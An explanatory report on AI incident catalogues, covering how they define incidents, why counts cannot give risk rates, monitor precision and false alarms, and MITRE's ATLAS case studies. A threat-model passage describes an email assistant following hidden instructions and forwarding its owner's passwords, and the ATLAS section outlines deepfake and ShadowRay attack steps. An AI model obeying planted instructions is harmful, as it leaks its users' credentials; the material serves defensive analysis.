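# AI incident catalogues and their use in risk estimates, false-alarm costs and post-incident reviews

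## Incidents, alarms and reviews: the basic ideas

An AI incident catalogue records events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A typical record gives the date, the system, the organisations that built and ran it, and the people it hurt, with links to the source documents. Some catalogues are public, while others are shared only among companies or between companies and a regulator. The two most prominent public ones, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Both hold hundreds of cases, mostly from news and trade media.

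People want AI incident catalogues for three purposes. An engineer planning a product wants to see what has gone wrong with similar products. An insurer or regulator wants to know how likely a given harm is. A company that runs automated checks on its AI system wants to know how many false alarms to accept for the harms those checks catch. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the first two among the uses of incident data, along with testing whether safety measures work.

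One well-described case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Estimating its probability requires a count of cases and some measure of how much people used the system. A decision about false alarms requires that probability, the cost of the harm, the cost of an alarm and a record of how the checks perform. A list of incidents does not supply the last two.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database works from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, written by two of its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026). They define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. For example, a self-driving car hitting a cyclist is an incident. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not judge whether each claim is true.

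A near harm is an event that would readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. For instance, a man is about to send money to a fraudster who is using an AI-cloned voice, and a bank employee stops the transfer. Because the guide requires outside intervention, the editors treat a robot's dangerous movement as a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down.

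Because of that condition, when an automated check built into an AI product blocks a harmful action, the event will usually leave no incident record, as with the self-stopping robot. The catalogue therefore omits most successes of built-in safeguards and leans towards harms that no safeguard caught in time.

A hazard is a danger that has not yet produced an event. For example, a paper describes a hazard if it shows that a class of models is vulnerable to an attack nobody has yet carried out. The AI Incident Database calls hazards "issues" and files reports of them separately from incidents.

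Definitions of these terms vary. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition covers both harms and near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger, and a list of severity tiers in Globaia's *Real-world incident record* classes near misses as hazards. The interrupted bank transfer is therefore an incident in one scheme and a hazard in another, and anyone who adds up totals from two catalogues has to check which scheme each follows. The AI catalogues took the word "incident" from aviation, where its meaning is narrower still. An aviation accident involves death or substantial damage, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it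 counts as an accident if it burns them.

### Counts, rates and exposure

An incident catalogue provides counts, but estimating risk requires a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, such as the miles a robotaxi fleet drove in a year.

A system with fewer recorded incidents can have a higher recorded incident rate if people use it less. Suppose a catalogue holds 30 incidents for an office assistant that companies use internally and 10 for a public chatbot. If people ran 10 million sessions with the office assistant and 1 million with the chatbot, the office assistant has 3 recorded incidents per million sessions and the chatbot has 10.

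Even that comparison assumes that the catalogue catches the same fraction of real incidents for both products. This fraction is the reporting share, and it enters the sum directly:

recorded count = exposure × true rate × reporting share

If half of the chatbot's incidents reach the catalogue, because journalists use it too, its true rate is 20 per million. If only a tenth of the office assistant's incidents become known outside the companies where they happen, its true rate is 30 per million, and the order reverses again. The 40 records contain neither exposure nor the share of incidents reported, so both have to come from other sources.

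The reporting share has been estimated in a few fields. Wei and Heim cite a study that put it at 91% for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten other reporting systems supplementing a central one. Public AI catalogues operate under much poorer conditions. Atherton and McGregor expect theirs to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations. The share can also change over time. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer by Frase and Dixon from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that reports from journalists, academics and other watchdogs tend to peak while a subject is new and then drop off. A falling count may therefore mean that a problem has become ordinary.

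### Threat models, priors and monitors

A threat model is a list of the ways a system could cause harm, with the actors, steps and consequences of each. For an AI assistant that reads email, one entry might be that an outsider sends a message with hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, forwarding its owner's passwords. Incident catalogues are most clearly useful for threat models as a source of entries the design team had not thought of.

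A prior is the probability someone assigns to an event before considering the evidence in the case at hand. If an operator believes that one session in 10,000 involves an attempt to steal data, the prior for the next session is 0.0001. Getting priors from a catalogue requires turning its counts into rates, which raises all the problems just described.

A monitor is an automated or human check that watches an AI system and raises alerts. For example, a second model can read each request to a chatbot and flag those that seem to ask for help with making a weapon. Any monitor's result for each item falls into one of the four cells in the table. The numbers are invented and describe 1,000 sessions, 50 of them harmful.

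| | Harmful behaviour | Harmless behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alert | Correct alert: 40 | False alarm: 60 |
| Monitor raises no alert | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 890 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful behaviour that triggers an alert, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that triggers an alert, here 60 out of 950, or about 6.3%.

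Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 60 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent users who trigger an alert, about one in sixteen in this example. Precision is the share of alerts that flag harmful behaviour. It is below half here, so most of the alerts a reviewer reads are harmless. At a fixed sensitivity and false-alarm rate, precision falls as harmful behaviour becomes rarer, so the prior matters to anyone setting up a monitor.

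An incident catalogue covers this table very unevenly. Most of its cases belong in the left-hand column, and many come from settings where no monitor was running. Correct silences never appear. A false alarm appears only when the alarm itself harms somebody. Atherton and McGregor give an unjustified account suspension as an example of a harm that may qualify. Ordinary false alarms, which irritate a user for a minute or take an analyst ten minutes to read, do not appear, so evidence about their frequency has to come from the operators of monitors.

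### Where the idea came from

AI incident catalogues most often cite civil aviation as their model. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed NASA's reporting system, explained why aviation collects incidents as well as accidents. Accidents are rare, so they give investigators few cases. The pilots often do not survive to explain what happened, and fear of liability distorts the testimony of those who do. Incidents are common, the crew survives to explain them, and there is usually no lawsuit.

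The case for sharing incident reports across companies came from a plane crash. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that in October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. United had shared the information only within the company. In the spring of 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Pilots and others still worried about reporting their mistakes to the body that could discipline them, so the FAA asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to take the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

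Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. NASA's analysts remove every identifying detail, return a strip of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original. In return for a report filed within ten days, the FAA waives the penalty for a violation if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the reporter had no finding against them in the previous five years. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts.

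Despite their number, the reports cannot show how often anything happens. The FAA warns that they represent only a portion of similar events, because people differ in whether they know of the system, how motivated they are to report and how serious they think an event was. It advises against using the reports for distributions or trends, but recommends them for finding hazards and the precursors of accidents. NASA includes a similar caveat with its sets of reports, saying that voluntary reporting makes it hard to infer how prevalent a problem is. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* pointed out this caveat in a set of 50 reports on drones.

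NASA's totals show why the warning is needed. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so a large part of that fall must be due to there being fewer flights. Changes in definitions can also affect the counts. The American statistics in *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* carry a note that a 1997 rule change brought smaller aircraft into one of the categories, which makes earlier and later years hard to compare.

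NASA also surveyed pilots directly to track safety-related incidents. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that reviewers advised against using that survey for rates or trends either.

The second model came from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. (The "exposures" in its name are security weaknesses, not amounts of use.) Others build on these numbers, for example by scoring each flaw's severity. The list held 141,076 entries in 2020. Most entries would count as hazards in the sense used above, since a flaw can get a number before anyone has exploited it.

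McGregor (2020), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that AI systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings", and that companies therefore kept making the same mistakes. He proposed a searchable archive, as in aviation, with a permanent number for each incident, as in CVE. He imagined a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and finds the case of a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The officer learns that no technical fix exists, but that clearly labelling translations as machine-made would help.

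This is a persuasive account of the first job. The claim that companies repeat mistakes because nobody has recorded them has less support. The paper offers individual cases and an analogy with aviation, but no count of failures that recurred because there was no record. The analogy is also loose. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970, but equipment and training improved over the same decades, and the figure does not isolate the effect of shared records. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that his system had saved lives, but conceded that it is "impossible to document a non-event". Aviation's official database also stores the findings of post-incident reviews, which are structured inquiries into what happened, why, and what should change, while the AI Incident Database began with press articles and other public documents from every setting in which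 people use AI.

McGregor also hoped that incident catalogues would help researchers measure trends. He complained that they could not easily show the rate at which incidents involving policing were changing, and offered a search that returned 14 such incidents. The 2026 guide, which he co-wrote, is much more cautious, and asks researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

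## Public catalogues built from news and documents

Before an event is added to the AI Incident Database, someone has to find a source, decide that the event qualifies and write it up, and some events drop out at each step. The running example in Atherton and McGregor's guide is a useful illustration of this process.

### From a court filing to a record

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings that cited legal authorities AI software had invented or misquoted. The firm apologised to the judge by letter on 18 April (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). In the letter, the firm said the errors included AI "hallucinations", or falsehoods that a language model makes up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for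 AI Hallucination* (2026).

An editor first enters a source, such as a news article or the firm's letter, as a report that keeps the source's own title, author, date and text. The editors then write a short, numbered account of the event, called an incident ID, and attach the reports to it as evidence. The AI Incident Database records the motion as *Incident 1558*, with three reports attached.

Before writing a new account, the editor searches the database for the same event, trying names, places, products and distinctive phrases. The editor would add a second article about the motion, or a report of a later court sanction, to Incident 1558. This rule stops a famous event from being counted several times. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, describe the matching as manual work that can be inconsistent. Using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, they tested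 software that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, leaving the final choice to an editor.

A faulty filing in another court is a different event. The editors call it a variant of a known incident if it involves the same AI system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harm. This is hard to establish for legal filings because firms often do not say which product they used. Where the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor advise a looser "related" link. Ten invented citations from one product could therefore be recorded as ten incidents, with nothing in the records to show that the product was the same. A paper warning that legal software invents citations would be classed as an issue, since it describes a danger but no specific event.

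The editor then checks five criteria: there was a specific event, an AI system is identifiable, the system helped cause the event, someone suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and the evidence is adequate. The motion meets all five criteria. It has a filing date and a named court, and the firm said that AI was involved.

To decide whether an AI system caused a harm, Atherton and McGregor recommend a but-for test of whether that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a company's AI project leaks employee data because of badly set passwords, the leak falls outside the database because it would probably have happened anyway. The invented citations meet the causal requirement because they probably would not have occurred without AI. But lawyers also miscite cases unaided, and Sullivan & Cromwell attributed only some of the errors to AI,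 so the record probably includes both AI and human errors.

The date of an incident is the day the harmful event occurred, here 9 April, even though the public learned of it later. An editor who cannot establish that day uses, in order of preference, the day harm first occurred, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the date of the first public report, or the publication date of the main source. Two incidents with the same date in the database may therefore have happened months apart.

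The description is usually one neutral paragraph of about 500 characters. It covers what happened, how AI was involved, who was harmed and any important immediate response. Editors add "reportedly" or "allegedly" where a fact is unproven, but the wording is only a rough guide to certainty. The title of Incident 1558 uses "reportedly" for Sullivan & Cromwell's filing of a motion with AI errors, although the firm had admitted it. Atherton and McGregor omit the word when they use the same case to show how a title should be written.

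Users can search the AI Incident Database by tags for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. The entry for Incident 1558 lists Sullivan & Cromwell and the general class "law firms" as users. It lists the builder only as "generative AI developers", because editors are not allowed to guess at an undisclosed supplier. Those harmed include the court, another law firm, clients and the court-appointed liquidators. A search by company misses every incident in which the supplier was not disclosed, so a low count for an AI developer may partly reflect customers' decisions not to name it.

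The editors can add later responses, such as a corrected filing, a fine, a refund or a new review procedure, but these notes are optional. They change the description only if new information alters the essential event, the harm or the role of AI. Atherton and McGregor do not want it to become a running news summary. Readers who want to know how a case ended will often have to read the attached documents or look elsewhere.

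### What the rules leave out

If a junior lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell had spotted the invented citations before the motion went to court, there would normally have been no incident, because Atherton and McGregor treat an error caught in a private draft as a product error or an issue. The same principle excludes the robot that shuts itself down. The database therefore cannot show how often legal software invents citations, or how many of them law firms catch.

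Other exclusions have a similar effect. Atherton and McGregor presume that the following do not qualify as incidents:

- failures on benchmarks, and model errors that stay inside testing
- demonstrations that an attack is possible, without exploitation that caused harm or credibly came close
- routine downtime and ordinary customer inconvenience
- forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product
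- aggregate claims that nobody can resolve into identifiable events

A source in one of these groups can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm. An attempted attack may count as near harm, for example, if it reached a real target and an independent circumstance stopped it. A blocked probe usually does not count. These rules are sensible for an archive of harm, but they exclude much of what AI developers most want to know about dangerous behaviour, because developers try to find that behaviour in testing.

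An event that caused no harm does not qualify, however many people it affected. A chatbot outage reported by thousands of people is excluded unless it caused more than annoyance, for example by interrupting emergency care. But the harm can be minor. A corrected court filing, brief damage to someone's reputation or an unjustified account suspension may be enough.

In 2026, more than 8,000 users of the chat platform Discord lost their accounts after its automated image checks flagged harmless pictures of grids, spreadsheets and chessboards as prohibited material. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 1585*. Discord said a bug had turned temporary upload restrictions into account bans and had stopped cleared accounts from being restored automatically. It later reinstated the accounts.

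Discord's case is a rare example of a false alarm that got into a catalogue, and it did so because a bug turned mistaken flags into account bans. Had the software worked as intended, the same flags would have led to temporary upload restrictions, which an editor might well have classed as a routine inconvenience. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* compared the roughly 8,000 affected accounts with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. That is about one user in 25,000, but it is not a false-alarm rate, because nobody has published how many harmless images Discord checked and flagged.

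### Uncertain cause, extent and severity

Even when an event qualifies, the editors often lack basic facts about it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that were hard to handle with their method.

The cause of an incident is uncertain partly because outsiders rarely see the AI system, and news reports seldom include its configuration or logs. Developers know more, but customers may have altered the system, and logs may be incomplete or lost. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. The but-for test also has a more fundamental problem, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe.

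The extent of an incident can be just as hard to settle. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty components, or when the harm ended, since many of the families' children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or record each family's case separately. The database has a single entry for it, Incident 101. Its incidents therefore have no fixed size, and one faulty motion, 8,000 mistaken bans and a scandal that brought down a government each count as one.

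Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Whether any one viewer was harmed is debatable, but Paeth and colleagues argue that there may still be harm to society. They include such cases but concede that these are perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

Judgements of severity depend heavily on who makes them. One classification scheme applied to the database, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Annotators still disagreed after the scheme's designers had refined the definitions and examples over several rounds. It was often unclear whether an intangible harm had happened or had only been possible. A different scheme, for technical causes, records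 uncertainty more openly by having annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential". In 2024 Georgetown's scheme covered 214 incidents and the scheme for causes covered 188, so each left out more than two-thirds of the database.

Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database is a selective public record, not a complete census of AI harm, and that it provides no comprehensive denominator for risk rates. They also warn that a lack of records for a country or industry is not evidence that it is free of incidents. Even counts for one product over time can mislead, because a system with the same name in 2022 and 2026 may be technically quite different.

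### Fame, language and editors' time

The bias towards famous cases was present from the start. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant built the first collection from an existing set of links. He took keywords from them, searched Google and read the promising results on the first three pages. This method finds widely covered events and tends to miss others. The database's maintainers therefore asked readers to treat the collection as one of "public incidents", not of all known incidents.

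Editors can correct for this bias, but each correction changes the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incident IDs added from May to July 2026, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press and worked backwards. Without that search, events that the foreign press had ignored might have been missed. The cluster could be misread as a sudden outbreak of AI incidents in Kosovo, and Atherton warns against such readings.

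The Kosovo search gives some idea of how much the database is missing from other countries. One editor searching one small country's press found about a tenth of the new records added that quarter. If similar searches elsewhere would find as many, the database contains only a small part of what local newspapers have already reported, not counting harms that no newspaper covered. That is a guess from one case, and fake videos are unusually common during an election. Researchers can make a better estimate where an independent record exists, as with California's crash reports for self-driving cars, which a later section covers.

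In the same three months, editors also added old events, such as Incident 1476, an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 after a facial recognition match. Totals for past years keep rising as editors work through older reporting, so a chart of incidents by year will usually understate the totals for the most recent years.

Editors have been adding incident IDs somewhat faster. Atherton counted 108 new IDs from November 2025 to January 2026, and the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April lists 109. Editors added another 148 in the next three months, bringing the nine-month total to 365 and the latest ID to 1618. The number of incidents may be slightly lower, since editors retire IDs they find to be duplicates.

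Maintaining the AI Incident Database takes people and money, and money is short. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, wrote that the project had always run on a tight budget and that its hosting costs had started to rise. In November 2025 alone, visitors transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. It had more than 400,000 active users that year and held over 5,000 reports. McGregor asked for donations and institutional support, but thought lasting income was most likely to come from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, was starting a one-year trial with a few such sponsors.

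Sponsors would get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". A sponsor that sells compliance software to banks may care more about banking incidents than about fake videos in Kosovo. Nothing in McGregor's appeal suggests that sponsors would choose the cases, but this arrangement is a reason to watch for changes in coverage.

McGregor doesn't say how many staff the database has. Much of the editorial work visibly goes through Atherton, who edited Incident 1558, compiles the roundups and co-wrote the guide. Volunteers supply some of the raw material, and Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 submitters by name in 2024. With so few people working on it, the database may add few incidents in a given quarter only because an editor was busy with something else.

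### The OECD's automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, avoids this bottleneck by using software to do the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process used since November 2024, which starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes in the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.

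A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards, so the label can depend on how journalists framed the story. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as severity and the people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their own countries. Finally, software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

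The OECD's monitor covers more than the AI Incident Database's incident list because it includes hazards as well as incidents. The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's daily output, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards. At those rates, the monitor adds as many entries in 5 to 15 days as the AI Incident Database's editors added from May to July 2026.

Some of those entries are probably duplicates. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD says later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. This may have happened with Meta's mistaken bans. The OECD's *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025), dated 16 June, describes thousands of wrongly suspended Instagram accounts. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) followed on 15 August. The two entries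 may cover separate waves of bans or one long episode that the press returned to. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have had to decide which it was before creating a second ID.

Discord's mistaken bans appear in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's catalogue. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) gives the same number of accounts and the same kinds of image as the AI Incident Database, and says that the bans took place between May and July. The text explaining the OECD's label attributes the bans to the AI confusing grid-like images with illegal content. According to the AI Incident Database, the bug that caused the bans was in how the system acted after an image was flagged. A safety engineer relying on the OECD's account would try to improve the image classifier, while one relying on the AI Incident Database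 would fix the software that acts on the classifier's output.

The human-edited record has a weakness too, in its choice of date. The AI Incident Database dates the episode 7 July, although the preferred date in its editors' guide is the day harm first occurred, which was in May according to the OECD.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and its methodology gives no accuracy figures for the models' labels. Automation means the catalogue is not limited by editors' time, but it still relies on news reports, which the OECD acknowledges cover only a subset of incidents. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions.

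### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC draws on much the same public reporting as the AI Incident Database, though Paeth and colleagues note that its methods and tools differ. Its scope appears broader, since its full name includes algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. A public dispute over a simple scoring formula could fit that description even if it involved no AI and no documented harm.

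The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explained how he built the tracker. The model summarises each incident and classifies the risk and its cause. In a separate step, it scores severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. For scoring, the model is given only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong scores.

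Mylius compared some of the labels with his own reading of the reports. He estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from what a human would give, and that a few were much further off. His estimate does not apply to current scores, because the tracker used a scale of 0 to 10 at the time and switched to a scale of 1 to 5 in June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025).

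A year later, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a more careful check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on joint labels. Eight language models labelled the same incidents. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, MIT measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

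The two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, though they had the same reports and instructions. Each made 100 severity judgments, one for every incident in each of ten categories. Such low agreement limits how closely any automated score can be expected to match human judgment. If two informed people agree only a little better than chance, much of the difference between a 2 and a 4 in the tracker may reflect who or what did the scoring.

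Several models did at least as well as the reviewers on severity, cause and broad type of risk. The models did worst at assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight models agreed with the joint answer less often than expected by chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human benchmark on every label.

That result is weaker than it sounds because MIT revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents on which it then measured the improvement. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back. The comparison also favours the models. They were scored on agreement with an answer that two people had reached after discussion, whereas the benchmark is how well those people agreed before discussion. A joint answer should contain fewer individual slips, so it is easier to match.

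The quality of the labels matters because people use the tracker to describe trends. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both drawn on it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* page reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share of incidents at the AI Act's "unacceptable" level has risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. The rise in "unacceptable" incidents depends on the label on which the models performed worst. The figure for generated media is more believable as a description of the records, since a fake video is easy to recognise from a news story. It may not describe the world as well, because a search like the one in Kosovo adds mostly fake videos, whatever is happening elsewhere.

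| Catalogue | Source of cases | What it includes | Latest size or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, court filings and other public documents | Harm and near harm, with hazards filed separately | IDs up to 1618 by the end of July 2026; over 5,000 reports in January 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Harm and hazards | About 10 or about 30 entries a day, on the OECD's two figures |
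| AIAAIC | Mostly news and trade media | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Hundreds of cases in 2025 |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | The same incidents, with automated labels | IDs up to 1116 on 23 June 2025 |

Adding these numbers together would count many events more than once, because the tracker's incidents are all in the AI Incident Database and the other catalogues draw on much of the same press coverage. These shared sources also make a pattern that appears in several catalogues weaker confirmation than it seems. If newspapers report less on hallucinated court citations, all of these catalogues will tend to show a decline, regardless of how many faulty motions lawyers file. Narrower collections, such as the Agent Incident Registry discussed later under threat models, can cover one kind of system more closely.

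## Confidential sharing and mandatory reports

AI failures inside companies usually don't make the news, so the public catalogues miss them. A trusted outside body can persuade companies to report these failures by promising confidentiality, as NASA does with pilots. Governments can also require reports by law. Both kinds of scheme now exist for AI, though all are new.

### MITRE's confidential scheme

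MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, runs the CVE list of software flaws. In October 2024 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, working with more than 15 companies, launched the AI Incident Sharing initiative. MITRE (2024) described the initiative's purpose as rapid and protected sharing of information about attacks or accidents involving AI systems. For example, a bank that lost money because a criminal fooled its face-recognition software could warn other banks without making the theft public.

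Anyone may submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a "trusted community", whose members receive anonymised records of other organisations' incidents. This access is the main reward for reporting. NASA's scheme gives pilots a stronger reason to report, since filing can spare them a penalty. MITRE has no penalties to waive, and its announcement mentions no legal protection for submitters. A company whose lawyers fear a lawsuit may well decide that it is safer not to report.

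According to Liaghati and Baker (2024), who headed ATLAS and the Center respectively, an organisation shares an incident under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. MITRE can then anonymise the data for the trusted community and combine many records to show trends. Liaghati told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024) that this lets companies share events without worrying about their reputations.

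Neither account explains which details MITRE removes. Deleting the company's name may not be enough to hide its identity, because specialists in a small industry can often recognise a case from the product and the date. Deleting those too would make the record safer to share but less useful to an engineer checking whether their own company uses the same product.

Liaghati said MITRE kept the number of required fields small to make reporting easier. MITRE has not listed those fields in its announcements. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) names four kinds of information that help others defend themselves: the AI components affected, the wider system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. The last is the most relevant to monitoring, since it could show whether an automated check or a customer's complaint revealed the problem.

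A short form should bring in more reports, but many of them may lack detail. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every record in the AI Incident Database has the core details, but the optional classifications are patchy. If MITRE's submitters also skip optional questions, the trusted community will learn that incidents happened but not always how anyone noticed them.

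Colter and colleagues based the reporting format on STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard for exchanging data about cyberattacks. A STIX record is a bundle of entries. It might have one entry for the attacker, another for the software flaw and a third for the method of attack, with further entries for the relationships between them. Security teams already have tools that read this format, so they can load an AI incident alongside their other threat data instead of retyping it from a document. MITRE also publishes its list of AI attack methods in STIX, so an incident record can refer to a method by its standard identifier.

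MITRE invites reports of accidents as well as attacks, but it chose STIX, a format designed for cyberattacks, which probably makes accidents harder to describe. The theft of a password involves an attacker, a method and a target, all of which are missing when a medical chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, even if the patient is badly hurt.

The initiative's partners also come mostly from the security industry and from companies that use AI. The launch list includes Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and HCA Healthcare, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Those four can still submit incidents, as anyone can. But the partners shaped the scheme, and their main concern is defending AI systems against outsiders rather than dealing with systems that misbehave without an attacker.

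### ATLAS and a case study

Although the shared incidents are restricted, MITRE publishes a separate collection of case studies in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public knowledge base of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides attacks into 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic has several techniques, or specific ways to achieve that aim. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and widely used knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

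An ATLAS case study breaks an attack into steps and matches them to techniques. Liaghati and Baker described one example in which two people in China modified a cheap phone so that it fed fake video to a face-recognition system. They made crude videos of moving faces from photos bought on the black market, used them to register accounts in a government tax system, and sent invoices through a shell company, stealing $77 million. A bank designing an identity check can use the steps to work out where its own system would have stopped the thieves.

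The ATLAS knowledge base draws on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers (MITRE, 2023). A count of its case studies is therefore not a count of harmful events, and a reader has to check whether each one describes an attack or a demonstration.

The ShadowRay case is a real attack. Its target was Ray, free software that companies use to run AI work across many computers at once. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, a copy of the ATLAS record on an independent website, has these main fields:

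| Field | Entry for ShadowRay |
|---|---|
| Type | Incident (researchers' demonstrations carry the label "exercise") |
| Target | Ray, on multiple systems |
| Summary | Ray lets users run any program on a group of computers without logging in, and its default settings may expose those computers to the internet |
| Tactics | Include reconnaissance, initial access and collection of data |
| Steps | Seven, using seven techniques |
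| Linked flaws | Five CVE numbers |

The steps of the attack are the most useful part for a designer because each suggests a different defence. Attackers looked for exposed computers, got in through the unprotected interface and gathered what they found, including passwords and access tokens for other services. They also used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A designer could close the interface, for example, or limit which passwords the machine holds.

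MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* adds that researchers first saw the campaign in September 2023 and last saw it in March 2024, and that its targets included education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations. Ray's developer did not patch the flaw because it disputed that there was one. The developer intended Ray only for tightly controlled networks, where a login would matter less. Colter and colleagues noted that security scans omitted the problem because of this dispute. A company that relied on those scans could have passed its checks while attackers were using its machines.

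Colter and colleagues put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion, while Liaghati and Baker put the financial impact at more than $1 billion. The small difference shows that these are rough estimates. Turning the case into a rate would also require knowing how many organisations ran Ray with the interface exposed and how many of them the attackers reached. ShadowRay is good evidence that leaving an AI system exposed can be expensive, but it provides little information about how likely any one system is to be attacked.

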